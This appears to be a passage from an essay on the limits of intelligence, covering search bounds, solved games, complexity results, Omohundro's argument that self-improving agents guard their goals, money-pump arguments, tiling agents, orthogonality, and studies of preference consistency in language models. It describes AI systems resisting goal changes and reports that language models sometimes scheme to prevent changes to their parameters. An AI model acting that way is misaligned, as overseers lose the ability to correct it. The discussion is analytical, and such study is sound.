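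A guessing game shows why there is a limit to how well any mind can do. One player picks a number from 1 to 1,024 at random, and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Going through the numbers one at a time takes more than 500 questions on average. Asking whether the number is above 512, and then halving the range again each time, takes ten. No mind can average fewer than ten, because it takes ten yes-or-no answers to tell 1,024 numbers apart, so a sensible child who halves the range already plays this game as well as possible.

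But a computer could play a million games while the child played one, remember every number, and share what it learned with thousands of copies of itself. Even with a limit on efficiency, speed, memory, the number of copies and accumulated knowledge can still grow. A physics student who is no better a learner than Newton can solve problems he couldn't, because she starts with three centuries of other people's results.

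In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person who played eight games a day would need almost 1,700 years to play that many. By Chollet's measure this was inefficient learning, but the program became far stronger than any human player. Even if people learn almost as efficiently as possible, a less efficient system can become much more capable with enough experience.

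Chollet treats speed and memory as separate from intelligence, and adds that people can mostly get them from external tools. Towell thinks the claim about tools is the weakest point in Chollet's argument. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at once and may never notice a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depend on how all of a protein's parts interact. AlphaFold does show that machines can find patterns that people can't hold in their heads, but not that they have a better conversion ratio, since it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Chollet could also reply that AlphaFold is itself an external tool.

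Towell's other main objection is that the ball is round only for the kinds of problems our ancestors faced. Like LeCun, he cites the no-free-lunch theorem, and as before, the theorem is too strong for a world with patterns. But he is right about the milder claim that the best learner depends on the tasks, just as the best mail-sorting program depends on the deadline.

People are also probably not very close to the bound. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human tester in ARC-AGI-3, part of a series of tests that Chollet started. So the median person had room to improve, at least at exploring unfamiliar puzzles. This isn't a full comparison of efficiency, because what Astra learned in its enormous training would also lower its score under Chollet's formula.

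One can deny that intelligence is a simple quantity without believing that its upper limit is near. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies this too and accepts that more intelligence doesn't always bring more power, but it still holds that there are levels AI hasn't reached.

### How close anyone is to the ceiling

Whether progress looks like a ball or a tower depends a lot on the domain.

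| Domain | Best possible result | Has anyone reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | A draw against careful play | Yes, many children |
| Checkers | A draw against perfect play | Yes, a computer program |
| Chess | The rules determine it, but nobody has computed it | Unknown |
| Go | The rules determine it, but nobody has computed it | Very unlikely |
| Forecasting | As accurate as information and chance allow | Unknown |
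| Mathematics | No known last problem | No |

Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta solved checkers in 2007, after 18 years of work. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the team proved that neither side can force a win. Chess has something like 10⁴⁴ positions and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. Both games must have perfect strategies, since in principle one could find them by working backwards from every final position, but no computer could get through that many positions.

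Computers have done this for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. In 1983 Ken Thompson's computer analysis showed that a king and two bishops nearly always beat a king and knight, although winning can take 66 moves. Experts had thought for more than a century that the side with the knight could often hold out.

The best programs may now be close to the highest possible level of play in chess as a whole. They draw so many games that organisers make them start from lopsided openings. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player could rarely beat a program that hardly ever makes a losing mistake.

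In Go, the gap between human play and the best possible play was enormous. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. A year later, AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0. After 40 days of training, it also won 89 games out of 100 against a stronger version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. People had studied the game for well over two thousand years, but Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human player, wrote after the online games that no human had even touched the edge of the truth of Go. These scores give only a minimum for the gap, since nobody knows how badly a perfect player would beat AlphaGo Zero.

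Chance limits how accurate a forecast can be, no matter how much thought goes into it. Researchers often grade a forecast by its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). For an event that has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and still scores 0.21 on average. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25, which is only slightly worse.

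Better information can lower this limit, but sometimes very slowly. If small errors in a weather model double every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately makes the forecast useful for only about ten more days. The limit also makes the 2026 tie between ten professional forecasters and ten bots hard to interpret from the scores alone. The bots may have been about as good as the people, with much better forecasts still possible, or both teams may have been so near the limit that even a far better mind would have scored only slightly higher.

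Mathematics is the best case for the tower. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements about numbers without a proof. Adding one of those statements as an axiom produces a new set with the same gap. Mathematicians haven't run out of interesting questions either. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow named P versus NP the new biggest open problem in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems in one night that October, but its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received, according to the same blog's *Open No More* (2026).

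### Physics, logic and hard problems

Physics limits how much any mind can compute. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵. Nobody will build a computer that reaches Lloyd's limit, which would be hotter than the centre of the Sun. But a computer a trillion trillion times slower would still be hundreds of billions of times faster than the chip.

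Making a mind larger also slows communication between its parts, because no signal can travel faster than light. Light needs about 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter, and in that time an ordinary processor goes through more than 100 million cycles. The parts of a planet-sized mind would therefore have to do most of their thinking separately. Such a mind would be more like a civilisation than a single thinker, and a compact mind might beat it at anything that requires quick reactions.

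Some abilities are logically impossible, however fast a mind runs. Turing proved that no general method can identify every program that runs forever, and this limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person. But the proof only rules out a method that works for all programs. Programmers often prove that a particular program will stop, and a better mind could do so for many more.

Other problems have a method that always works but takes far too long. Computational Complexity's post on P versus NP gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A proposed group is easy to check because it contains only 44,850 pairs, but there are far too many possible groups to try, and nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.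 Most experts believe that no such method exists, which is what "P ≠ NP" means. If they are right, no ordinary computer could solve every large problem of this type quickly, however intelligent its program.

This matters less in practice than it seems, because the problems people care about are often easier than the worst cases. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that, apart from breaking codes, researchers are running out of real-world problems they would need P = NP to tackle. A proof that P ≠ NP would establish a limit on every mind, but that limit might have little effect on what a mind could get done.

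### Limits that fell and limits that held

Experts can also be wrong about where a limit is. Until October 2026, many of them relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, such as "invite Ann, or don't invite Bob, or invite Carl". With 100 choices there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Much faster methods than trying them all have existed for decades, but according to the hypothesis, every method takes at least 2^(cn) time for *n* choices, where *c* is a fixed number above zero, so the time must grow exponentially with the number of choices.

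OpenAI's AI found a method for which that factor keeps shrinking towards 1. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow explains that the exponent now grows in proportion to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), more slowly than *n* itself. Anthropic's AI found a separate algorithm that also refutes the hypothesis, described in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The hypothesis had never been proved, but was an educated guess that had survived since 1999.

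The refutation changes the theoretical limit but makes no difference to anyone with a real 3-SAT problem. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 choices and conditions. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow adds that the algorithm provides nothing new for many related problems, including the travelling salesman problem.

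About two years before several limits like this were refuted, Gasarch wrote down why experts believed in them. He published the notes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One of his examples was 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The known methods took about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and most experts thought that nobody could do substantially better. Gasarch's reasons were that many people had tried and failed, and that it was his opinion. He had a better reason for believing that P ≠ NP, since a fast method for one of NP's hardest problems would solve all the others. AI has since helped to refute the 3SUM conjecture but not P ≠ NP. Years of failure by human experts were only indirect evidence about what is possible.

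Some limits have become more certain. Matrix multiplication combines two square grids of numbers into a third, and AI models do it constantly. The schoolbook method needs *n*³ multiplications for grids with *n* rows. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) traces how researchers reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, 2.376 in 1990, and 2.371177 by August 2026. In October OpenAI reduced it to 2.25. Gasarch thought 2.25 was "pretty" enough to be the final answer, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

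OpenAI did so the next month. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) explains that any method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For grids with 1,000 rows, that is about 2.8 million, against a billion for the schoolbook method. By this measure, no future mind will find an exponent below 2.25. Such a mind might still find a faster way to multiply real grids, because the proof doesn't cover methods that work directly on the bits of the numbers, and the exponent alone doesn't determine which method is fastest at a practical size.

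A proof often shows that a limit exists without showing exactly where it is. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. They showed that the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute a quantity called the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. But according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the best known method needs about 2ⁿ steps, far more than the proved minimum. A better mind might close most of that gap or none of it.

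So a physical mind has limits, but we can infer little from that about how far above us they are. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the schoolbook method of multiplication needs about 350 times as many steps as the proved lower bound, and nobody knows how close to that bound a method could get. Yudkowsky makes the same point about superintelligence by comparing it to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a flame-retardant jumpsuit to protect anyone.

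## Whether an advanced mind would settle into fixed goals

A mind could become stable long before it reached any physical limit because it saw no reason to change its goals or its way of deciding. Many writers on AI expect advanced systems to become stable in this way and to defend their goals against anyone who tries to alter them. If they are right, self-improvement leads to a kind of end state, even if intelligence has no upper limit.

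### Omohundro's argument

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) starts from the fact that achieving almost any goal takes space, time, matter and usable energy. A system with inconsistent preferences can use up these resources without getting anything it values. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles for ever.

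Animals have weaknesses like this. Omohundro once watched a male bird attack its own reflection in a car bumper for hours and return every day for a month. Evolution removes such a weakness only if the situation comes up often enough. A self-improving machine could search for its weaknesses in advance, including ones that no rival had found, and rewrite itself to remove them. Omohundro concludes that all such machines, whatever their original design, would converge on the "rational economic agent" of the textbooks. This agent has a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The agent picks the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome.

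Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) adds that such a machine would protect its utility function. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the example of a robot that values only winning at chess and wins 100 games a day. Someone offers to make it value checkers too, after which it would win 60 games of each. Judged by the new values, that is an improvement from 100 wins to 120. But the robot has to decide by its current values, and it would win 40 fewer chess games a day, so it refuses.

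The conclusion depends on the robot judging its future by its present goal. A robot that judged each future by whatever goal it would have *then* could switch to a goal that is already met, such as the number 1 being odd, and be perfectly satisfied. Omohundro also warns against a goal like "make the register that counts my wins as large as possible", which a robot could achieve without playing any chess.

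Omohundro allows some exceptions. A machine short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use. Another might acquire a real desire for revenge and show it to its enemies to make its threat credible. One that had lost a war might accept a partial change of goals to avoid destruction. He considers these cases rare, though the last two would matter in a world with several powerful machines.

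### A money pump

In philosophy, a "money pump" is a series of trades that exploits muddled preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) illustrates it with an academic who has three possible contracts in 1955.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the grander title is worth more to her than the $500 she would give up. But she prefers C to A because $1,000 is too much to give up. She holds contract A, and a corrupt dean offers her swaps at $20 each.

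| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again.

If she knew the whole scheme in advance, she could escape it. She would see that taking B at the second trade leads to paying for A at the third. She prefers C to A, so she would stop after the first trade, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one.

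Gustafsson answers with a scheme that works even on someone with foresight. The dean first offers to let her keep A, with no further offers, for $20. If she declines, he offers her B. If she declines that too, she can choose freely between C and A. Reasoning backwards, she knows that she would pick C at the last step. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B when offered it. Declining the first offer would therefore get her B, and she prefers A to B even after paying $20, so she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by declining both offers and then choosing it.

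This is a good argument against circular preferences, but Omohundro needs a much stronger conclusion. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, and circular preferences violate only one of them.

| Condition | Meaning | Cost of violating it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them exactly equal | Possibly a loss, but an avoidable one |
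| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A sure loss, if preferences are complete |
| Independence | Preferring A to B means preferring a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever the other prize is | A sure loss, if preferences are complete |
| Continuity | No outcome is so good or bad that the odds stop mattering | No sure loss |

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, explains the last row. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some horror, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. The agent lowers its risk each time it pays, though the choice may look foolish. A machine that assigned infinite badness to infinite suffering would behave this way, and Bales sees no reason why a capable machine couldn't.

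### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the more serious problem. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) describes a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither. If she valued them exactly equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. The dollar probably wouldn't change her preference, so she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*.

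Gaps in her preferences can cost her money. She might swap the egg for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either. But unlike the academic with her contracts, she can always avoid a losing trade by following the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she would therefore keep the album. Thornley shows that, as long as she can foresee the offers and her preferences don't go in a circle, this rule protects her from every such pump and never makes her act against a preference.

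An agent like this doesn't maximise expected utility, because its ranking is incomplete, yet it has no obvious reason to change. One critic replied to Thornley with a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump can't have circular preferences. The critic acknowledged that the proof assumes the agent can put a price on every swap, which rules out gaps in its ranking. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it shows only that preferences can't be circular, not that the agent must maximise expected utility.

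Gustafsson could object that the rule makes a choice depend on the past, while he thinks only the options still ahead should count. He may be right about rational people. But for predicting what machines will do, it matters more whether a capable system could follow the rule, and a programmer could write it in a few lines.

Other critics say that someone who refuses the egg minus a dollar has in effect started to prefer the album, so the rule gradually fills in the gaps in their preferences. This is partly right, but how the gaps are filled depends on the order of the offers. Someone who began with the album and gave it up for the egg would later refuse the album minus a dollar. Two copies of the same agent could therefore end up behaving as if they had opposite preferences, without either having made a mistake.

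### How much exploitation matters

Bales also doubts that capable agents will remove every weakness. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences are circular even though no member's are. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because hardly anyone can run a money pump on them.

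Immunity to money pumps also gives less protection than it seems to, because swindlers mostly rely on lies, threats and better information, which work even on people with perfectly consistent preferences. Engineers might protect a machine better by teaching it about fraud than by making its preferences perfectly consistent.

A machine would also have difficulty repairing its own circular preferences. The academic could break her circle by coming to prefer A to C, but she would then pay to swap C for A, which is the worse contract by her *present* preferences. Breaking the circle at either of the other two points has the same drawback. Omohundro's chess robot keeps its goal because an agent judges changes by its present preferences, and the same principle gives an agent with circular preferences a reason against each repair. The agent may make a repair anyway, if the money pump costs it enough,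 but the argument doesn't determine which one.

### Consistency without a goal

Even an agent that met all four conditions might not pursue anything in the ordinary sense. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, points out that one can describe any behaviour as maximising utility by assigning a value of 1 to doing exactly what the agent does in each situation and 0 to doing anything else. By this standard, a robot that only twitches maximises utility perfectly. So does the academic who loses $60, if she values holding C at two o'clock, B at three and A at four.

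So the theorem doesn't predict that a machine will resist being switched off or try to gather resources. Those predictions require a machine that cares about how the world turns out, as Omohundro's chess robot does. The better reason to expect such machines is that developers reward AI systems for finishing programs and solving problems. A system that goes round in circles does neither, so training tends to weed out circular behaviour, at least in the situations that come up in training. This argument seems strong, but it depends on what developers choose to reward, so it doesn't show that every intelligent mind must develop this way.

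A weaker version of Omohundro's claim survives these objections. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes the pressure towards consistency as a force on creatures that already have preferences, though one that may be too weak to matter. Bales similarly expects the risk of being exploited to push AI some way towards maximising expected utility, mostly in situations it often faces.

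### Trusting a successor

A machine with a clear goal would still need to verify that its improvements preserve that goal. Researchers call an agent *reflectively stable* if it stays stable when it examines itself. Such an agent can still replace its hardware and most of its code. Omohundro's machines, for example, would keep the same goals while continually redesigning themselves to approach the best behaviour their resources allow, a form of bounded optimality.

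The theoretical machine in Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* rewrites itself only when it has proved that a particular rewrite would bring more utility than continuing to search for a better one. It begins with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal, and its information about the environment, and part of its code searches for proofs. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, notes that the machine may even delete this part and that its goal can be anything the user likes.

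A Gödel machine can stop changing either because nothing could improve its design or because a better design exists but the machine can't prove from its axioms that it is better. The two cases might look the same from the outside. So a mind that sees no reason to change may be far from the best possible one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined a related problem in 2013. They wanted an agent that would approve a successor with the same goal, which could approve another, and so on, like identical tiles spreading across a floor. As *Tiling agents*, a short LessWrong article, explains, for an agent that relies on logic, trusting its successors means being able to prove that their conclusions will be true. Suppose that the first agent acts only when it can prove, in some system of axioms T, that an action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule,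 and reasons like this:

1. My successor will act only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. So for anything it does, there will be a proof in T that the action is safe.
3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So everything my successor does will be safe.

The agent can't prove step 3. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", T can already prove S itself. Let S be "0 = 1". If T could prove that any proof it gave of "0 = 1" would be reliable, T would prove that 0 = 1 and be worthless. So a sound system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

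Löb's proof uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself and means "if T proves L, then S". The proof assumes that T can prove "if T proves S, then S".

1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T can also prove *that* it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical.
2. Combining this with what L means, T proves S.
3. By the assumption, S is then true. So if T proves L, S is true.
4. That conclusion is simply L, and every step of the reasoning was available within T. So T proves L.
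5. By steps 1 and 2, T proves S.

The first agent could get around the obstacle by checking each of its successor's actions in advance, but then it would gain little from a faster successor. It could also adopt an extra axiom, "whatever T proves is true". This lets it approve a successor that uses plain T, but not one that also has the extra axiom. Each generation would have to reason with a weaker system than the last, and an agent that started with a hundred such axioms could approve a line of only about a hundred successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

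Engineers don't demand this kind of proof, and people trust their students and children without one. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about later work on tiling, suggested that research might go faster if the top level of the system's learning method stayed fixed. The case for high standards is that errors accumulate. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has a 37% chance of surviving a million changes.

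Today's self-modifying programs rely on tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues report that when coding agents edit their own code, an agent's score on a programming benchmark can be a poor guide to how much its later versions will improve. Tests of a system's behaviour may be similarly unreliable for predicting which goals its later versions will have.

### Goals that lose their meaning

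An agent could preserve its goal perfectly through every change and still not know what to do. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, notes that an agent states its goal in terms of its *ontology*, the kinds of thing it takes the world to contain. If the agent adopts a better ontology, its original goal may no longer be well defined, and it has to resolve this before it can plan.

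Suppose engineers in 1890 had built a machine to set off pairs of fireworks, a light year apart, at exactly the same moment. In the physics of the time, that was a clear instruction. Then the machine learns from the theory of relativity that observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. If two fireworks go off together for an observer at rest relative to the Sun, they go off about 53 minutes apart for someone travelling from one towards the other at the Earth's orbital speed. The machine could use the Sun, the Earth or the centre of the galaxy as its standard, but its original goal doesn't specify which, because the engineers didn't know there was a choice.

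Preventing changes to the goal's wording wouldn't help, since its meaning would still be in doubt. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for such cases, and tests some candidates on simple examples. Often the damage will be small. For example, people still wanted tables after learning that they are mostly empty space. But a goal like "protect people" could be hard to apply to exact copies of a person's mind, and two sensible interpretations of it might then recommend very different actions.

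If a mind still had physics or psychology to learn, its stable goals would be provisional. Even if it did not want to change them, it might sometimes have to decide what they were.

### One final form or many

Omohundro describes rational systems as an "attracting surface" in the space of self-improving systems. Different machines could end up at different points on that surface. Even if every self-improving machine became a perfect utility maximiser, they could have completely different utility functions, and each would defend its own.

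Bostrom makes the same point about intelligence in his *orthogonality thesis*, which is roughly that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. A strong chess program is a small-scale example. It scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores. With the sign of every score reversed, it searches just as skillfully for moves that lose. Bostrom says "almost" because a few combinations fail. A tiny mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a superintelligence whose goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay superintelligent for long.

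The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers often move from this to claims about which goals are likely, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair, because if developers could reliably give machines kind goals, the thesis would still be true but hostile AI would be unlikely. Even so, the possibility alone is enough to show that the word "superintelligence" doesn't specify a mind's goals. Two systems could each outperform people in every domain and still have opposite goals, such as preserving the rainforest and clearing it.

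*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the idea of a single overriding goal. Evolved agents such as humans have many values and no separate module that holds a utility function. The essay argues that having many values keeps an intelligent agent adaptable in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to eliminate them. This is a good objection to the caricature of a machine that cares only about paperclips, but a weaker one to utility functions, which can include many values. Someone who values both friendship and work, and values each extra hour of either a little less, will divide her day between them and still be maximising a utility function. Having many values conflicts with Omohundro's picture only when there is no rate of exchange between two of them, as with the egg and the album.

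*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* discusses whether all minds, as they develop, become utility maximisers, called VNM-agents after von Neumann and Morgenstern. The arguments so far suggest that they don't. An agent with gaps in its preferences and a rule for avoiding bad trades looks just as stable, and even utility maximisers would differ in what they wanted.

### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The argument runs as follows:

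1. Superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise requires *general* intelligence, which lets people step back from a problem and question how they have framed it. The second requires *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. A mind with general intelligence could ask whether its goals were worth pursuing, so it might not keep whatever goal it started with. If both premises use "intelligence" in the same sense, Müller and Cannon think at least one of them is false. They accept that instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

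One reply is that instrumental intelligence would be enough for an AI to escape human control. Hacking, persuasion, engineering and military planning require flexible thinking about means, including the ability to reframe a problem, but they don't require asking whether the final goal is worthwhile. A general, for example, can find a new way to win a war without questioning whether he should be fighting it.

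Another reply is that a superintelligence would reflect on its goals but would not necessarily change them as a result. Reflection needs some standard, and a machine that values only chess could follow every step of the case for valuing human life and still reject it because accepting it would lead to less chess. People do change their minds about what matters, but usually because they already care about several things that conflict, as when a smoker wishes she didn't want cigarettes because she also wants to be healthy. It is also possible to understand a moral system without living by it, as an atheist historian of the medieval church does.

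Müller and Cannon could answer that a mind hasn't understood the question "what should I want?" if it treats it as "what would serve what I already want?" Whether that is true depends on whether there are moral truths that would motivate any rational being who grasped them, which is an old dispute in moral philosophy. If there are, a sufficiently reflective mind might settle into *good* goals, and superintelligence could have one final form after all. Otherwise, reflection alone will leave different minds with different goals.

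Bostrom's 1990s definition of superintelligence required "general wisdom". If wisdom includes choosing worthwhile goals, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible by definition. His later definition requires only cognitive performance. A paperclip maximiser would be equally dangerous whether or not it counted as superintelligent, so the argument for risk has to use the later definition or another word for the machine.

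### Preferences in current models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested whether AI models become more consistent as they become more capable, by asking language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Choices are inconsistent when they form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would form a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The models' rate fell steeply as they got larger, and was below 1% for the largest. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

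*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found similar results for financial choices. On an index where 1 means no circular preferences, models ranged from 0.957, for the small Qwen 3 (8B), to 1.000, for Llama 3.1 (70B) and OpenAI's leading models. However, some models that nearly always had a clear preference treated two identical portfolios differently, which suggests they were responding partly to how the question was laid out.

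Models don't always answer the same way twice, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that such variation isn't irrational in itself, for models or for people. A stricter test is whether the variation fits a single underlying ranking plus random noise. If it does, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of this pattern too large for noise to explain in every combination of model and dataset it examined.

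As the title suggests, several rankings predicted the choices better than one. Such a model resembles the board with Alice, Bob and Carol, whose individually orderly rankings don't combine into an orderly whole. Both results can be true, since a model that picked A over C only 75% of the time would fail the stricter test without its preferences forming a circle.

It is also unclear how far these preferences guide what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between the two, citing earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Omohundro's argument is about agents that act to get what they prefer, so consistent answers to a questionnaire are only weak evidence for it. Larger models may simply be better at answering as one consistent character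 would.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) looks at models' errors instead of their stated preferences. It divides error into *bias*, the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and *variance*, the tendency to go wrong in different ways. In a room at 20°, a thermometer that always reads 22° has only bias, while one that reads 18° half the time and 22° the other half has only variance. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show bias. In an artificial task that the researchers built, variance came to make up most of the error as models grew. One would expect the opposite if larger models were settling into fixed goals, though an artificial task can't show that the same happens in ordinary use.

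The most direct evidence for Omohundro's view would be a model that protected its goals. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* notes that language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their parameters. They may do so because capable minds converge on guarding their goals, or because their training text contains many predictions and stories about machines that do this. One way to find out would be to train a capable model on text without such material and see whether it still resisted changes to its parameters.

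## Whether a mind that keeps learning can be finished

A mind with perfectly stable goals could still have almost everything to learn. Ilya Sutskever, whose company is trying to build a superintelligence, expects something more like a gifted teenager than the machine in most stories about superintelligence, which knows how to do everything as soon as it is switched on.

### A superintelligent fifteen-year-old

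In Patel's November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever blames two terms for the usual picture. "AGI" suggests a machine that can do everything. "Pre-training", the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, made models better at nearly everything at once. He thinks that together the two ideas set too high a standard, one by which "a human being is not an AGI". People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, so they rely on continual learning, acquiring new knowledge and skills throughout life.

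Sutskever pictures a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an excellent and eager student who doesn't know very much yet. Its makers would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn the job by trial and error. Patel reads OpenAI's charter as describing a finished mind that already knows how to do every job in the economy. He suggested that Sutskever instead meant a mind that can *learn* to do every job, and Sutskever agreed.

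The claim that a human isn't an AGI is correct under definitions that test a long list of professional skills, but not under those that give enough weight to the ability to learn. That ability is probably what most people mean when they call humans generally intelligent.

This picture fits the word "superintelligence" less well. On its first day in a hospital, the 15-year-old would be worse than every doctor there, so by Bostrom's definition it wouldn't be superintelligent yet. Sutskever asks where on the curve of continual learning a superintelligence would be, but doesn't say. One answer is to treat learning as a domain in itself. If people need ten years to become good surgeons and the machine needs ten weeks, it greatly exceeds them at learning surgery. But at ten weeks per job, a single machine would need about 190 years to learn a thousand jobs, so being able to learn any job is very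 different from being able to do them all.

Sutskever cares about learning because he thinks current models are bad at it. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does very well after 100. He and Patel expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever says today's models are like the first, but even more extreme. He also notes that people learn mathematics and programming well, although evolution can't have prepared them for either, and infers that humans may have a better general method of learning. That's plausible, but abilities that evolved for language or planning might help with mathematics too.

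### The learner and what it has learned

Sutskever's picture depends on separating a way of learning from the knowledge it produces. *From AGI to ASI* makes the same separation for AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so for a fair comparison it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method, scored over a whole lifetime of learning. Comparing AIXI with a trained model would require giving AIXI the same training data first, because otherwise the model would have knowledge that AIXI had not yet had a chance to learn.

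AIXI's method is complete from the start, and learning changes only its beliefs. In the earlier coin game, two heads raised its probability that the coins were biased from 20% to 45%. If both coins come up heads again, the probability rises to 72%, and after ten such rounds it is above 99.99%.

After those ten rounds, the learner has practically nothing left to learn from the game. So a learner can finish if its world is small enough. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the example of checkers, where a program that already plays perfectly can't improve its results by learning more.

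They argue that most AI systems in real use are in a different situation, and that the best ones would never stop learning. The world changes by itself, as when parts wear out or a law is amended. The system's own actions change it too. For example, a service that keeps recommending thrillers may alter what its users like. People change their minds about what they want from the system, and situations come up that its training didn't cover. These points rest on the "Big World Hypothesis", the idea that the world is too complex for any agent inside it to represent fully.

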